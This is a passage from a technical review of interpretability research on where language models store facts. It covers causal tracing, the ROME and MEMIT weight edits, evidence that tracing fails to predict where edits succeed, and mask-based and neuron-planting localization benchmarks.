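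Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they used only GPT-2 small and only fine-tuning, and they suggest trying ROME on the complements next. ROME would be informative because it changes the weights differently. It uses gradient descent only to find the vector that a feed-forward matrix should output for the new fact, then calculates the change to the matrix with a formula. If the circuits were also hard to edit with ROME, a badly chosen step size for the weight updates could not fully explain the difficulty.

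## Editing the layers where causal tracing finds a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to find the layers that matter most when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. To test this localization, the researchers developed ROME, which rewrites one feed-forward matrix in that region. The edits worked, and they took this as evidence that the region holds the facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing results for individual facts and found almost no relationship between them.

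### Causal tracing on one prompt

Causal tracing damages a model's input, then repairs one internal state at a time to see which repair restores the answer. It takes three runs. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and the experimenter saves the output of every layer at every token. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise only to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" to 0.001.

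The restored run uses the same noisy input, but at one token and one layer the experimenter replaces the noisy state with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute as usual. The tracing effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

effect = p(restored) − p(corrupted).

Suppose restoring a state at "le", the last piece of "Needle", raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462. The effect is 0.461, half of the 0.922 lost to the noise. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a grid of effects for the prompt. A single feed-forward layer adds little, so experimenters usually restore five or ten adjacent feed-forward layers together. With a window of five, the score for layer 6 measures the effect of restoring layers 4 to 8.

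Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

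A state at layer 15 contains everything that the first 15 layers computed from the clean subject, so its effect does not come from layer 15 alone. Restoring the outputs of feed-forward and attention blocks separately shows more clearly what each contributes. At the last subject token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues also restored a clean state while keeping that token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Doing the same with attention outputs did not produce this pattern.

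They proposed that the middle feed-forward layers add facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one middle layer is no evidence that the old fact was in that layer rather than in one of its neighbours.

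### The ROME edit

ROME treats W, the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, as a memory that returns a value v for each key k, so that Wk = v, where k and v are column vectors. The key is the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues averaged these activations over 50 short random texts ending with the subject, so that the edit would not depend on one context.

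The value v is the output that the layer must produce for the model to give the new answer. Gradient descent searches for this vector while every weight stays fixed. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, because moving the Space Needle to Paris should not change what kind of thing it is. ROME then changes the matrix in one step:

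W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The difference v − Wk is what must be added to the layer's current output for k to get v. C is the covariance matrix of the keys, computed as KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. This change to W alters the outputs for the sampled keys less than any other change that makes the layer return v for k, measured by the sum of squared differences. It has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of (C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

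A layer with two neurons and two outputs shows what C does. Let the first output favour France and the second Italy, and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0). Paris has the key (1, 1), for which the layer returns (3, 0), and the edit should make it return (0, 3). The sampled text contains the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then:

- C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), and the denominator is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
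- Λ = (−3, 3) / 1.25 = (−2.4, 2.4).
- The change has the rows (−0.6, −2.4) and (0.6, 2.4), so W′ has the rows (1.4, −1.4) and (0.6, 2.4).

| Key | Output before | Output after ROME | Output if the edit ignores C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Lyon (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| A rare subject (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1.4, 2.4) | (−0.5, 1.5) |

Both versions move Paris to Italy, but the one without C also moves Lyon. With C, most of the change falls on the second neuron, which ordinary text uses less, so Lyon stays in France and most of the damage is to the rare subject.

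A very small denominator can also make the weight change enormous. Benz and colleagues reproduced such a failure in GPT-2 XL by editing the continent of China to Antarctica. The subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, a combination earlier work had identified as dangerous. The size of the weight change and the denominator were both off by three orders of magnitude, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. An edit can therefore fail badly for numerical reasons unrelated to where the fact is located.

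The formula also contains no information about where the old fact was stored. Gradient descent finds v with the rest of the model running, so if other layers still make "Seattle" more likely, it can find a vector strong enough to outweigh them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the same formula to matrices in Mamba, which is not a transformer, on the grounds that any linear map can serve as this kind of memory.

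MEMIT, a successor to ROME, edits many facts at once. It spreads the change over several adjacent feed-forward layers and calculates that change from all the keys and target values together.

### The first results

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to teach a model. Each record includes rewordings of the prompt and prompts about neighbouring facts. The false answers were ones that the model found improbable compared with the true ones. Results for 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL were as follows:

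| Method | New answer beats the old one | Same, on rewordings | Neighbours keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, small changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

These scores require only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, so a third answer may still be the most probable. Even so, ROME was the only method that did well on both rewordings and neighbours. The knowledge-neuron edits of Dai and colleagues barely improved on the unedited model.

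Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at different tokens and layers. It worked best at the last subject token, and success on reworded prompts peaked at layer 18, close to layer 15, where the tracing effect peaked. They concluded that they accurately understood where the model stores facts. But both peaks are averages over many facts. Middle layers could have the best average editing results and the largest average tracing effects even if the trace of a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit that fact.

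### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested this with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was a stored fact to locate. ROME and MEMIT usually edit layers 4 to 9, but the traces of many facts peaked elsewhere, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The number of peaks near the first and last layers depends partly on the tracing window, but Hase and colleagues repeated the main analysis with a window of ten layers and got nearly identical results.

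For each fact, they applied ROME separately at nine layers, from the first to the last. They measured success with a rewrite score, the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before)),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.90. The average was 99% at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

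If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work better at a layer with a large tracing effect for that fact. Hase and colleagues measured the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score, which measures an edit's success. At layer 6 it was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse where the effect was larger, and at most other layers it was close to zero. They also used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation (R² = 0.947), the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

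The figure of 0.947 mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest, so it does not mean that choosing well among the other layers makes a large difference to the rewrite score. The reported prediction errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 in the rewrite scores. Scores average above 96% in every layer but the last, so they can only vary that much if edits in the last layer almost always fail.

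This also means that most layers had little variation left for tracing to explain. Success on rewordings is a better test in this respect, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of its variation, but tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points. The high scores are also hard to reconcile with the idea that an edit must replace the fact where it is stored, since ROME succeeded at layers where tracing had found little or nothing.

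To check whether their result arose because facts are spread across every layer, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The R² values were almost the same as before, at 0.927 for layer and 0.020 for tracing. Their conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a localization method that sets clean states to zero instead of restoring them in a noisy run.

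The best layer to edit also depends on the measure. Edits to early and middle layers did best on the new fact itself, but edits to later layers did less damage to the model's general description of the subject. When the average included this second measure, the differences between layers shrank and the best region moved slightly towards the middle.

In the experiment on GPT-2 small, circuits with half of the model's weights failed to learn false facts, whereas in GPT-J, editing a single feed-forward matrix at almost any depth was enough to add them. The models and editing methods differ, but the GPT-J result shows that a model can learn false facts with only a small share of its weights trainable if the rest of the model works normally.

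### Four other ways to edit

Inserting a false fact might be the wrong test. Tracing measures how a model recovers a true answer from a noisy input, so Hase and colleagues designed editing problems that resemble it more closely. They used four methods on each problem: ROME on one layer, MEMIT on five, and fine-tuning with small weight changes on one layer or five. The five-layer edits matched the five layers that tracing restored. Their example prompt is about which country the Autonomous University of Madrid is in, and the true answer is Spain.

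| Problem | Aim of the edit | R² from layer alone, across methods | Largest gain from adding tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" probable | 0.677 to 0.947 | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer from the noisy run probable | 0.067 to 0.751 | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" improbable | 0.643 to 0.925 | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 0.383 to 0.905 | 0.011 |
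| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" probable when the subject is noisy | 0.345 to 0.697 | 0.032 |

Fact Forcing was a partial exception. It has little practical use, but it uses the same input and target as tracing, and the tracing effect did predict editing success to some degree. The gain was about 3 points for both kinds of fine-tuning and less than 1 point for ROME and MEMIT. The other problems had similar targets but a clean input, so the noise probably creates the relationship. When the subject is noisy, the edited layer has to supply the missing information itself, much as a restored state does.

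Tracing added at most 0.3 points in Fact Erasure, even though the location of the old fact should matter most in that problem. However, the edit only had to make "Spain" less probable. It could do that without removing the old fact, by making other answers more probable and leaving the weights behind "Spain" unchanged.

### Why edits work in other layers

Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh the sum of the others, whether that layer comes before or after them. They stated the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Training the weight *c* in the toy model overrode the old answer in the same way.

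An example from GPT-2 XL fits this explanation. Benz and colleagues projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary after each layer to see which token ranked highest. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the unedited model showed the first sign of South Africa at layer 39, and "South" became the top token at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact inside the usual recall process, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. This is a single example, however, and "Germany" might have appeared early only because gradient descent had optimised the edit's value vector to make that answer nearly certain.

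Hase and colleagues themselves found it surprising that a fact can enter the residual stream at almost any layer, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cited a 2021 study of BERT to show that changing the order of layers does little harm, while Hase and colleagues cited the same study to show that arbitrary swaps do great harm. Both can be right if a model tolerates swaps between similar layers but not between distant ones. That would explain why the middle layers are interchangeable for editing, but not why edits at layers 1 and 25 also succeed.

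A more general explanation is that tracing finds where the model carries information about the answer while it processes a prompt, which is different from finding where a change can alter the answer. In a network that adds up contributions from many layers, the places where an edit can work may be much more numerous than the places tracing finds.

This matters for many studies besides ROME, because researchers often check a localization by editing the place it identifies. A successful edit shows that the place influences the output, but when edits succeed nearly everywhere, it does not distinguish that place from the others. A failed edit is informative only when the same edit works elsewhere and the experimenter has ruled out numerical causes.

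Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Is Editable*, drew a different conclusion from similar evidence. They applied MEMIT to different groups of five layers, found that the choice hardly affected editing success, and inferred that the model stores knowledge across the whole network. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the result would be the same if a fact were stored in one layer and edits to other layers could override it.

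### What tracing got right

Hase and colleagues did not reject causal tracing. It had drawn attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. It also helped Meng and colleagues design a method that outperformed the alternatives, although the traces of individual facts did not show which layer to edit.

The choice of token affects how well an edit works. When Deng and colleagues moved ROME's edit from the last token of the subject to the last token of the question, its accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1%, and its accuracy on rewordings fell from 68.4% to 23.6%. MEMIT showed similar drops.

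The last subject token may be a good place for an edit because its key is stable, even if the model recalls the fact somewhere else. In a GPT model, a token cannot attend to later ones, so the key at the end of "Space Needle" is the same whatever words follow. The key at the end of a question depends on the whole wording, so rewording the question may produce a key that the edit does not match.

Tracing is also too imprecise to justify choosing a single layer. Benz and colleagues traced three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and got peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20 of GPT-2 XL. Two wordings of the Space Needle fact peaked at layers 18 and 14. In these few examples, the peaks all fall in a broad region in the middle of the model, but the exact layer changes with the wording.

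### How later work chooses layers

Locate-then-edit methods first locate a fact and then edit the weights there, and much of the work in 2026 still starts from the original findings. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes early feed-forward layers as the standard place to edit and the last subject token as the best source of the key. *Moir* (2026) traced three models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and each time edited the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. This training seems unlikely to have moved the facts themselves by six layers. A change in how the model processes prompts, or a nearly flat peak, would explain the shift more simply.

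Other researchers have stopped using tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirmed the weak correlation in more models, and chooses the layer from gradients for the old and new answers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing layers in Gemma3, a model that also accepts images. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers, 95.2% in the layers with the largest tracing effects, and 96.0% when a separate module chose layers for each input. The gaps were wider on a fine-grained test of generalization, where the scores were 70.9%, 75.0% and 76.3%. Tracing did somewhat better than a fixed choice of late layers, though the choice made little difference to most of the scores.

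### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model starts with an answer that is all blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Every position can attend to every other. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, asked whether the findings about ordinary models also hold for these models. They paired two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary models of similar size, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. Dream and Qwen2.5 are an especially close match because Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights.

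Causal tracing pointed to the early and middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token in all four models. The peaks were weaker and broader in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence. MEMIT also worked best at the last subject token. In the diffusion models, words after the subject can affect this token's key, so a perfectly stable key cannot fully explain why editing works well there. The best layers for editing overlapped with the layers found by tracing but did not match them exactly. Park and Jo cited Hase's result and chose the layers by measuring edit success directly.

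The edits then ran into a different problem. CounterFact answers are mostly one token long, and on longer answers the diffusion models did much worse. The table gives the share of successful edits, with 200 facts per length for each pair:

| Tokens in the new answer | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | LLaMA-3 | Dream | Dream, corrected | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | – | 98% | 97% | – | 100% |
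| 2 | 60% | 87% | 95% | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 76% | 92% | 47% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% | 89% | 34% | 80% | 95% |

MEMIT had fitted its value vector to a prompt with the whole answer blank. To produce "Inter Miami", however, the model may fill in "Inter" first and then have to predict "Miami" from a partly filled answer. In LLaDA, revealing one correct token broke between 33% and 53% of the edits that had worked with the whole answer blank. The correction fits the value vector to partly filled answers as well. It raised LLaDA's success on four-token answers from 27% to 73% without changing the edited layers or the formula for the weights. The earlier failures therefore came largely from the value vector and are not evidence that diffusion models store longer facts in other layers.

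### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace each feed-forward layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts. A router sends each token to a few experts, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token. A fact could therefore be located in particular experts within a layer, but an edit can also fail in more ways.

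*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei et al., 2026) treats each expert as a separate key-value memory and edits the experts in layers 3 to 7. The main obstacle is that a change in one layer alters the input to later routers, which may then select different experts. To prevent this, the method allows changes only in directions nearly absent from the keys of other prompts, a stricter constraint than the one ROME's covariance matrix imposes. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3, the edits succeeded on 99.3% of the new facts and 94.1% of rewordings, and 81.0% of the tests on neighbouring facts passed. Fine-tuning layer 7 scored 80.7%, 64.0% and 41.4% on the same measures. The method worked less well on GPT-OSS-20B, where 95.9% of the edits succeeded but only 44.1% of the rewordings did, fewer than with fine-tuning.

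In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a layer's effect comes from a single expert. They restored outputs at the last token of the prompt and measured how much the model's score for the true answer rose relative to its score for a false one. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 had the largest effect. One expert in that layer accounted for 51.4% of the effect on average, and restoring that expert's output from a different fact did not help. In Mixtral, which uses two of eight experts per token, the selected expert did worse than other active ones, but the pair chosen by the router did better than other pairs. A layer's large effect therefore does not have to come from a single expert.

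Gu and colleagues made their successful edits in layers 3 to 7 of almost the same model, far from layer 44. The two studies looked at different tokens, so this may not be another case of edits working far from where tracing finds the fact. Lu and colleagues restored states only at the end of the prompt, where the late layers matter in other models too, so they could not have found an early site at the subject. They also note that the effects they measured do not identify where knowledge is stored.

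Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, located experts without adding noise. They asked the same factual question in 12 to 42 languages and looked for experts that the router used more when the model answered correctly. They then switched those experts off, about 20 out of roughly 6,000, and asked again:

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air: correct answers lost | Qwen3-30B-A3B: correct answers lost |
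|---|---|---|
| Those selected for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those selected for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The middle row is a valuable control because it shows that the selected experts matter for the particular question, not just for answering questions in general. Hase's comparison between tracing and editing found no such specificity for layers. The two results do not conflict, because switching experts off is a removal test rather than an edit.

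The experts for a given question were spread over many layers, and the model could often reach the answer in other ways. In GLM-4.5-Air, only 69 of 381 questions became unanswerable in every language. The method also requires questions that the model gets right in some languages and wrong in others, and it worked much less well on questions the model got right in more than 80% of the languages. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that such facts are more robust, and caution that the experts they found may support some step of retrieval without storing the fact.

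## Removing facts with masks and planting them in chosen neurons

Switching off parts of a model is a stricter test of where a fact is stored than editing them. An edit can override the old answer from almost anywhere because the experimenter can choose whatever values work, whereas a removal can only set weights to zero. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 for small sets of weights whose removal suppresses chosen facts but not others. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) trained sentences into randomly chosen neurons, so they knew which neurons the localization methods should find.

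### Training a mask for removal

Bayazit and colleagues trained masks with the same logits and straight-through estimator as the GPT-2 circuits, but with the opposite aim. Their masks picked out weights to delete instead of weights to keep, and the losses applied to the network that remained:

L = 1.5 · KL(U ‖ p_rest) on the target facts
+ KL(p_full ‖ p_rest) on control facts
+ KL(p_full ‖ p_rest) on ordinary text
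+ λ · average of σ(*l*).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so the first term pushes the remaining network toward giving the right answer no more probability than any other token. The next two terms keep its other predictions close to those of the full model, and the last keeps the deleted set small.

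The facts came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge. Each target set held 11 to 40 related facts with one-token answers, such as "A region is a location". The researchers used thousands of other facts as controls during training and tested the masks on held-out control facts. The control facts shared no subject or object with the targets, so the test left out the facts the masks were most likely to damage, such as other facts about the same things.

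The masks covered only the attention and feed-forward matrices in the upper half of the layers, about 42.5 million weights in GPT-2 small. For the seven WordNet sets, the masks deleted an average of 1.4% of these weights, or roughly 600,000. Bayazit and colleagues measured the effect in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average negative log probability. A perplexity of 162 means a typical answer has a probability of 1/162, or 0.6%.

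| Removed from GPT-2 small | Target facts (162.4 before) | Control facts (73.2 before) | Ordinary text (37.7 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained mask, 1.4% of weights | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random 1.4% of weights | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Trained mask, 4.7% of neurons | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random 4.7% of neurons | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The weight masks were highly selective. The random masks deleted the same share of each matrix as the trained ones, so the difference in their effects cannot come from how the deletions were spread across matrices. Neuron masks were less selective and damaged the control facts more than random removal did. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that one neuron may contribute to many facts, so that no set of neurons is responsible for only the targeted facts.

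The average rise in perplexity overstates the typical suppression. The rise ranged from 62 for facts about buildings to 2,217 for facts about magnitude. Log probability fell by 1.1 on average, which leaves an answer with about a third of its former probability. Many of the associations were also weak to begin with. The right answer ranked 45th on average before the removal and 366th after it.

The method also worked in larger models. In GPT-2 XL, deleting 0.7% of the weights in the upper half of the model raised average perplexity on three target sets by 537, from 75, while random deletion raised it by 1.6. The method still had some side effects, raising perplexity on control facts by 3.2, from 30.8, compared with 0.1 for random deletion.

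The selectivity depends on the loss terms that protect other predictions. When Bayazit and colleagues dropped the term that protects control facts, perplexity rose by 21,141 on the targets and by 1,698 on the controls. It is apparently easier to suppress a dozen facts by damaging factual recall in general than by removing only those facts.

### Why a necessary weight need not store the fact

A fact can disappear from a model's answers while the weights that store it remain intact. Suppose that after "A car is a" the word "vehicle" has a score of 5, while "house" gets 6 from one weight and −4 from another, a total of 2. Between these two words, "vehicle" has a probability of 0.95. Deleting the weight that contributes −4 raises "house" to 6, and the probability of "vehicle" drops to 0.27, although its own score is still 5. This kind of deletion also lowers the suppression loss, because the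 loss measures only how far the probabilities are from equal.

A deletion can also block the route from a stored fact to the output. Bayazit and colleagues tried masks over different numbers of layers in GPT-2 small:

| Layers the mask could cover | Target facts | Control facts |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | +243 | +11.8 |
| Last nine | +670 | −1.4 |
| Last six | +870 | +0.4 |
| Last three | +1,185 | +4.2 |

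These averages cover four target sets with very different results, so their exact order may not mean much. Masks limited to the last three layers could still suppress the facts. The facts may be stored in those layers, but the result would be the same if the layers only read out what earlier layers had retrieved. The twelve-layer search could have chosen the same weights as the three-layer search, but it found a worse solution. Mask training therefore does not reliably find the best set of weights to delete, and the set it finds depends partly on which layers the experimenter includes in the search.

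For the same reason, a random mask is a limited control. It is the same size as the trained mask, but it is not the product of a search, whereas training adjusted the choice among 42.5 million weights over 40,000 steps. Bayazit and colleagues cite earlier work that used trained masks as a substitute for fine-tuning, which shows that a mask can change a model's behaviour in useful ways. Suppressing a few chosen answers may be another such change.

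Fine-tuning after the removal gives some evidence about whether the facts were gone. Bayazit and colleagues made a mask for the facts behind 363 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, and then trained the remaining network on the test's separate training questions. When they trained only a new answer layer, accuracy on the 363 questions was 22.8%, barely above the 20% expected by chance and 14.4 percentage points below the full model's accuracy. Random deletion lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. When they used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to every layer and leaves the original weights fixed, accuracy fell by only 4.0 points, compared with 1.8 for random deletion.

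The model could hardly have learned most of the missing facts from other questions, so it probably still contained much of what it needed. It may also have learned to pick answers from other cues, which would raise its accuracy without restoring the facts.

Splitting the 363 questions into two halves showed that a large part of the accuracy loss was not specific to the deleted facts. With only the answer layer trained, a mask for the first half of the facts lowered accuracy by 15.1 points on that half and 7.0 on the second. A mask for the second half lowered it by 9.9 points on that half and 7.3 on the first.

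The suppression may also depend on wording. For each fact, Bayazit and colleagues trained the mask on the phrasing that GPT-2 predicted best. On three of the WordNet sets, removal more than tripled the perplexity of the answers after those phrasings. With 20 other phrasings, perplexity rose by 492 to 916. They present this as generalization, but the unmodified model's perplexity on these less predictable phrasings was already about 3,200, so the proportional rise was only around a fifth. The comparison is rough because a few very improbable answers can dominate such averages.

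In another experiment, Bayazit and colleagues trained masks to find weights that could still produce the target answers after all other maskable weights were removed. Only 0.2% of the maskable weights were needed. Deleting these from the full model raised perplexity by 154 on the targets but also by 84 on the controls. They concluded that such weights may compute a function that expresses the facts, even if the full model doesn't rely on them for those facts. Ge and colleagues trained their circuits in much the same way, so the same caution applies to their results.

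### Different runs find different weights

If particular weights stored a set of facts, and removing the facts always required removing those weights, then every mask for those facts would contain them. Bayazit and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by training masks from three random starting points for each of three target sets. Of the weights that appeared in at least one of a set's three masks, only 3.7% appeared in all three.

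Three random sets of the same size would share about 0.005%, so the masks overlapped far more than expected by chance. But masks for three *different* target sets, trained from the same starting point, shared 3.6%, so the weights that the masks have in common probably help suppress many kinds of answers, not just one set of facts.

Deleting the shared weights confirmed that they mattered little:

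| Weights deleted | Share of maskable weights | Target facts | Control facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mask | 1.2% | +379 | +0.7 |
| Weights in all three masks | 0.1% | +7.9 | +3.7 |
| Weights in at least two masks | 0.5% | +4.9 | +4.5 |
| Weights in any mask | 3.1% | +1,984 | +44.9 |

So each mask worked mainly through weights that the others left alone. This could happen if many weights each contribute a little to an answer. Suppose ten weights add 1 each to a score, and the answer needs a score of 8. Deleting any three suppresses the answer, and two runs can delete completely different sets of three. Alternatively, the masks might interfere with the output in different ways, as in the "house" example. The overlap figures are consistent with both explanations. Under either one, a mask identifies one of many possible sets of weights, not *the* location of the fact.

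However, the suppressed facts did not return when Bayazit and colleagues deleted a few more weights at random, so the effect did not depend on removing one exact set of weights. The masks also shared a coarser structure. They were densest in the attention blocks of layers 7 and 12, especially in a few heads and in the value weights. Those were the first and last layers that the search covered, so the pattern may partly reflect that limit.

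Chen and colleagues found similar results for circuits, so in GPT-2 small more than one subnetwork can be sufficient for a fact, and removing different subnetworks can suppress it.

### Sentences planted in random neurons

Checking whether a mask identifies the right location for a fact requires knowing where the fact is. Chang and colleagues therefore created a benchmark, INJ (short for injection), in which the locations are known. It uses 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus.

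For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and randomly chose 1% or 0.1% of its feed-forward neurons from all layers. They trained only the outgoing weights of these neurons, the vectors v_i in the key-value formula, and froze everything else. They stopped training when the average negative log probability per token fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical token probability above 95%. The model could then recite the sentence when given its first token.

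In GPT-2 small, 0.1% is 37 of 36,864 neurons. Their outgoing weights number about 28,000, or 0.02% of the model. In the largest model tested, Pythia-6.9B, it is 524 neurons. Chang and colleagues compared five ways of scoring neurons:

- Zero-Out deletes one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the sentence.
- Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing vector.
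- Integrated Gradients is the attribution formula that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons.
- Slimming trains a mask with values between 0 and 1 to keep predicting the sentence with few neurons.
- Hard Concrete does the same but pushes the mask values close to 0 or 1.

Each method selected a fixed share of the neurons in every layer. The table gives the share of planted neurons among those selected when Chang and colleagues had planted the sentence in 0.1% of the neurons. The first figure in each cell is for selecting 0.1% of neurons and the second is for selecting 0.5%.

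| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56% / 94% | 48% / 68% | 46% / 82% |
| Slimming | 59% / 94% | 35% / 70% | 49% / 71% |
| Zero-Out | 54% / 91% | 14% / 32% | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 54% / 85% | 14% / 30% | 29% / 40% |
| Activations | 11% / 52% | 8% / 31% | 34% / 60% |
| Random | 0.1% / 0.5% | 0.1% / 0.5% | 0.1% / 0.5% |

All five methods gave real information about location, and the two that train masks did best. Chang and colleagues think this is because a mask weighs many neurons together, while the other methods score each neuron separately. But when each method named as many neurons as the experimenter had planted, about half the neurons named by even the best methods were wrong in most cases. In GPT-2 XL, about 86% of those named by Integrated Gradients were wrong, which is a reason for caution about the knowledge neurons it finds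 in large models.

The test was also easier than the task would be in practice, because the planted neurons and the neurons selected by each method were both spread evenly over the layers. When Chang and colleagues ranked neurons across the whole model instead, the methods favoured the lower layers, and the score of Integrated Gradients in GPT-2 XL fell from 14% to 2.5%. However, even a good method might not get a perfect score, because some of the trained neurons may have contributed nothing to the recitation and would be correctly left out.

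### Deleting text that a model already recites

The second benchmark, DEL, used text that models had memorized during their original training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, addresses and the digits of pi. They used each localization method to choose neurons for one passage, then set those neurons to zero in every layer except the lowest. Finally, they measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in the other memorized passages.

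The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows when they deleted 0.5% of the neurons per layer:

| Method | GPT-2 XL: target passage | GPT-2 XL: other passages | Pythia-6.9B: target passage | Pythia-6.9B: other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Zero-Out | −46.1 | −4.8 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
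| Activations | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The two mask methods again damaged the target most. This is better evidence of location than the suppression that Bayazit and colleagues achieved, because they trained their masks directly on deletion, while the masks here were trained to keep a passage and had not been optimized for the deletion test.

But the located neurons also mattered for other text. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the neurons that Hard Concrete chose for one passage lowered accuracy on each of the other passages by, on average, a quarter as much as on the target. The damage depended partly on subject matter. In GPT-2 XL, deleting the neurons for one mailing address harmed recall of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible were confused in a similar way. The methods also failed to separate the order of the zodiac signs from the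 order of the planets.

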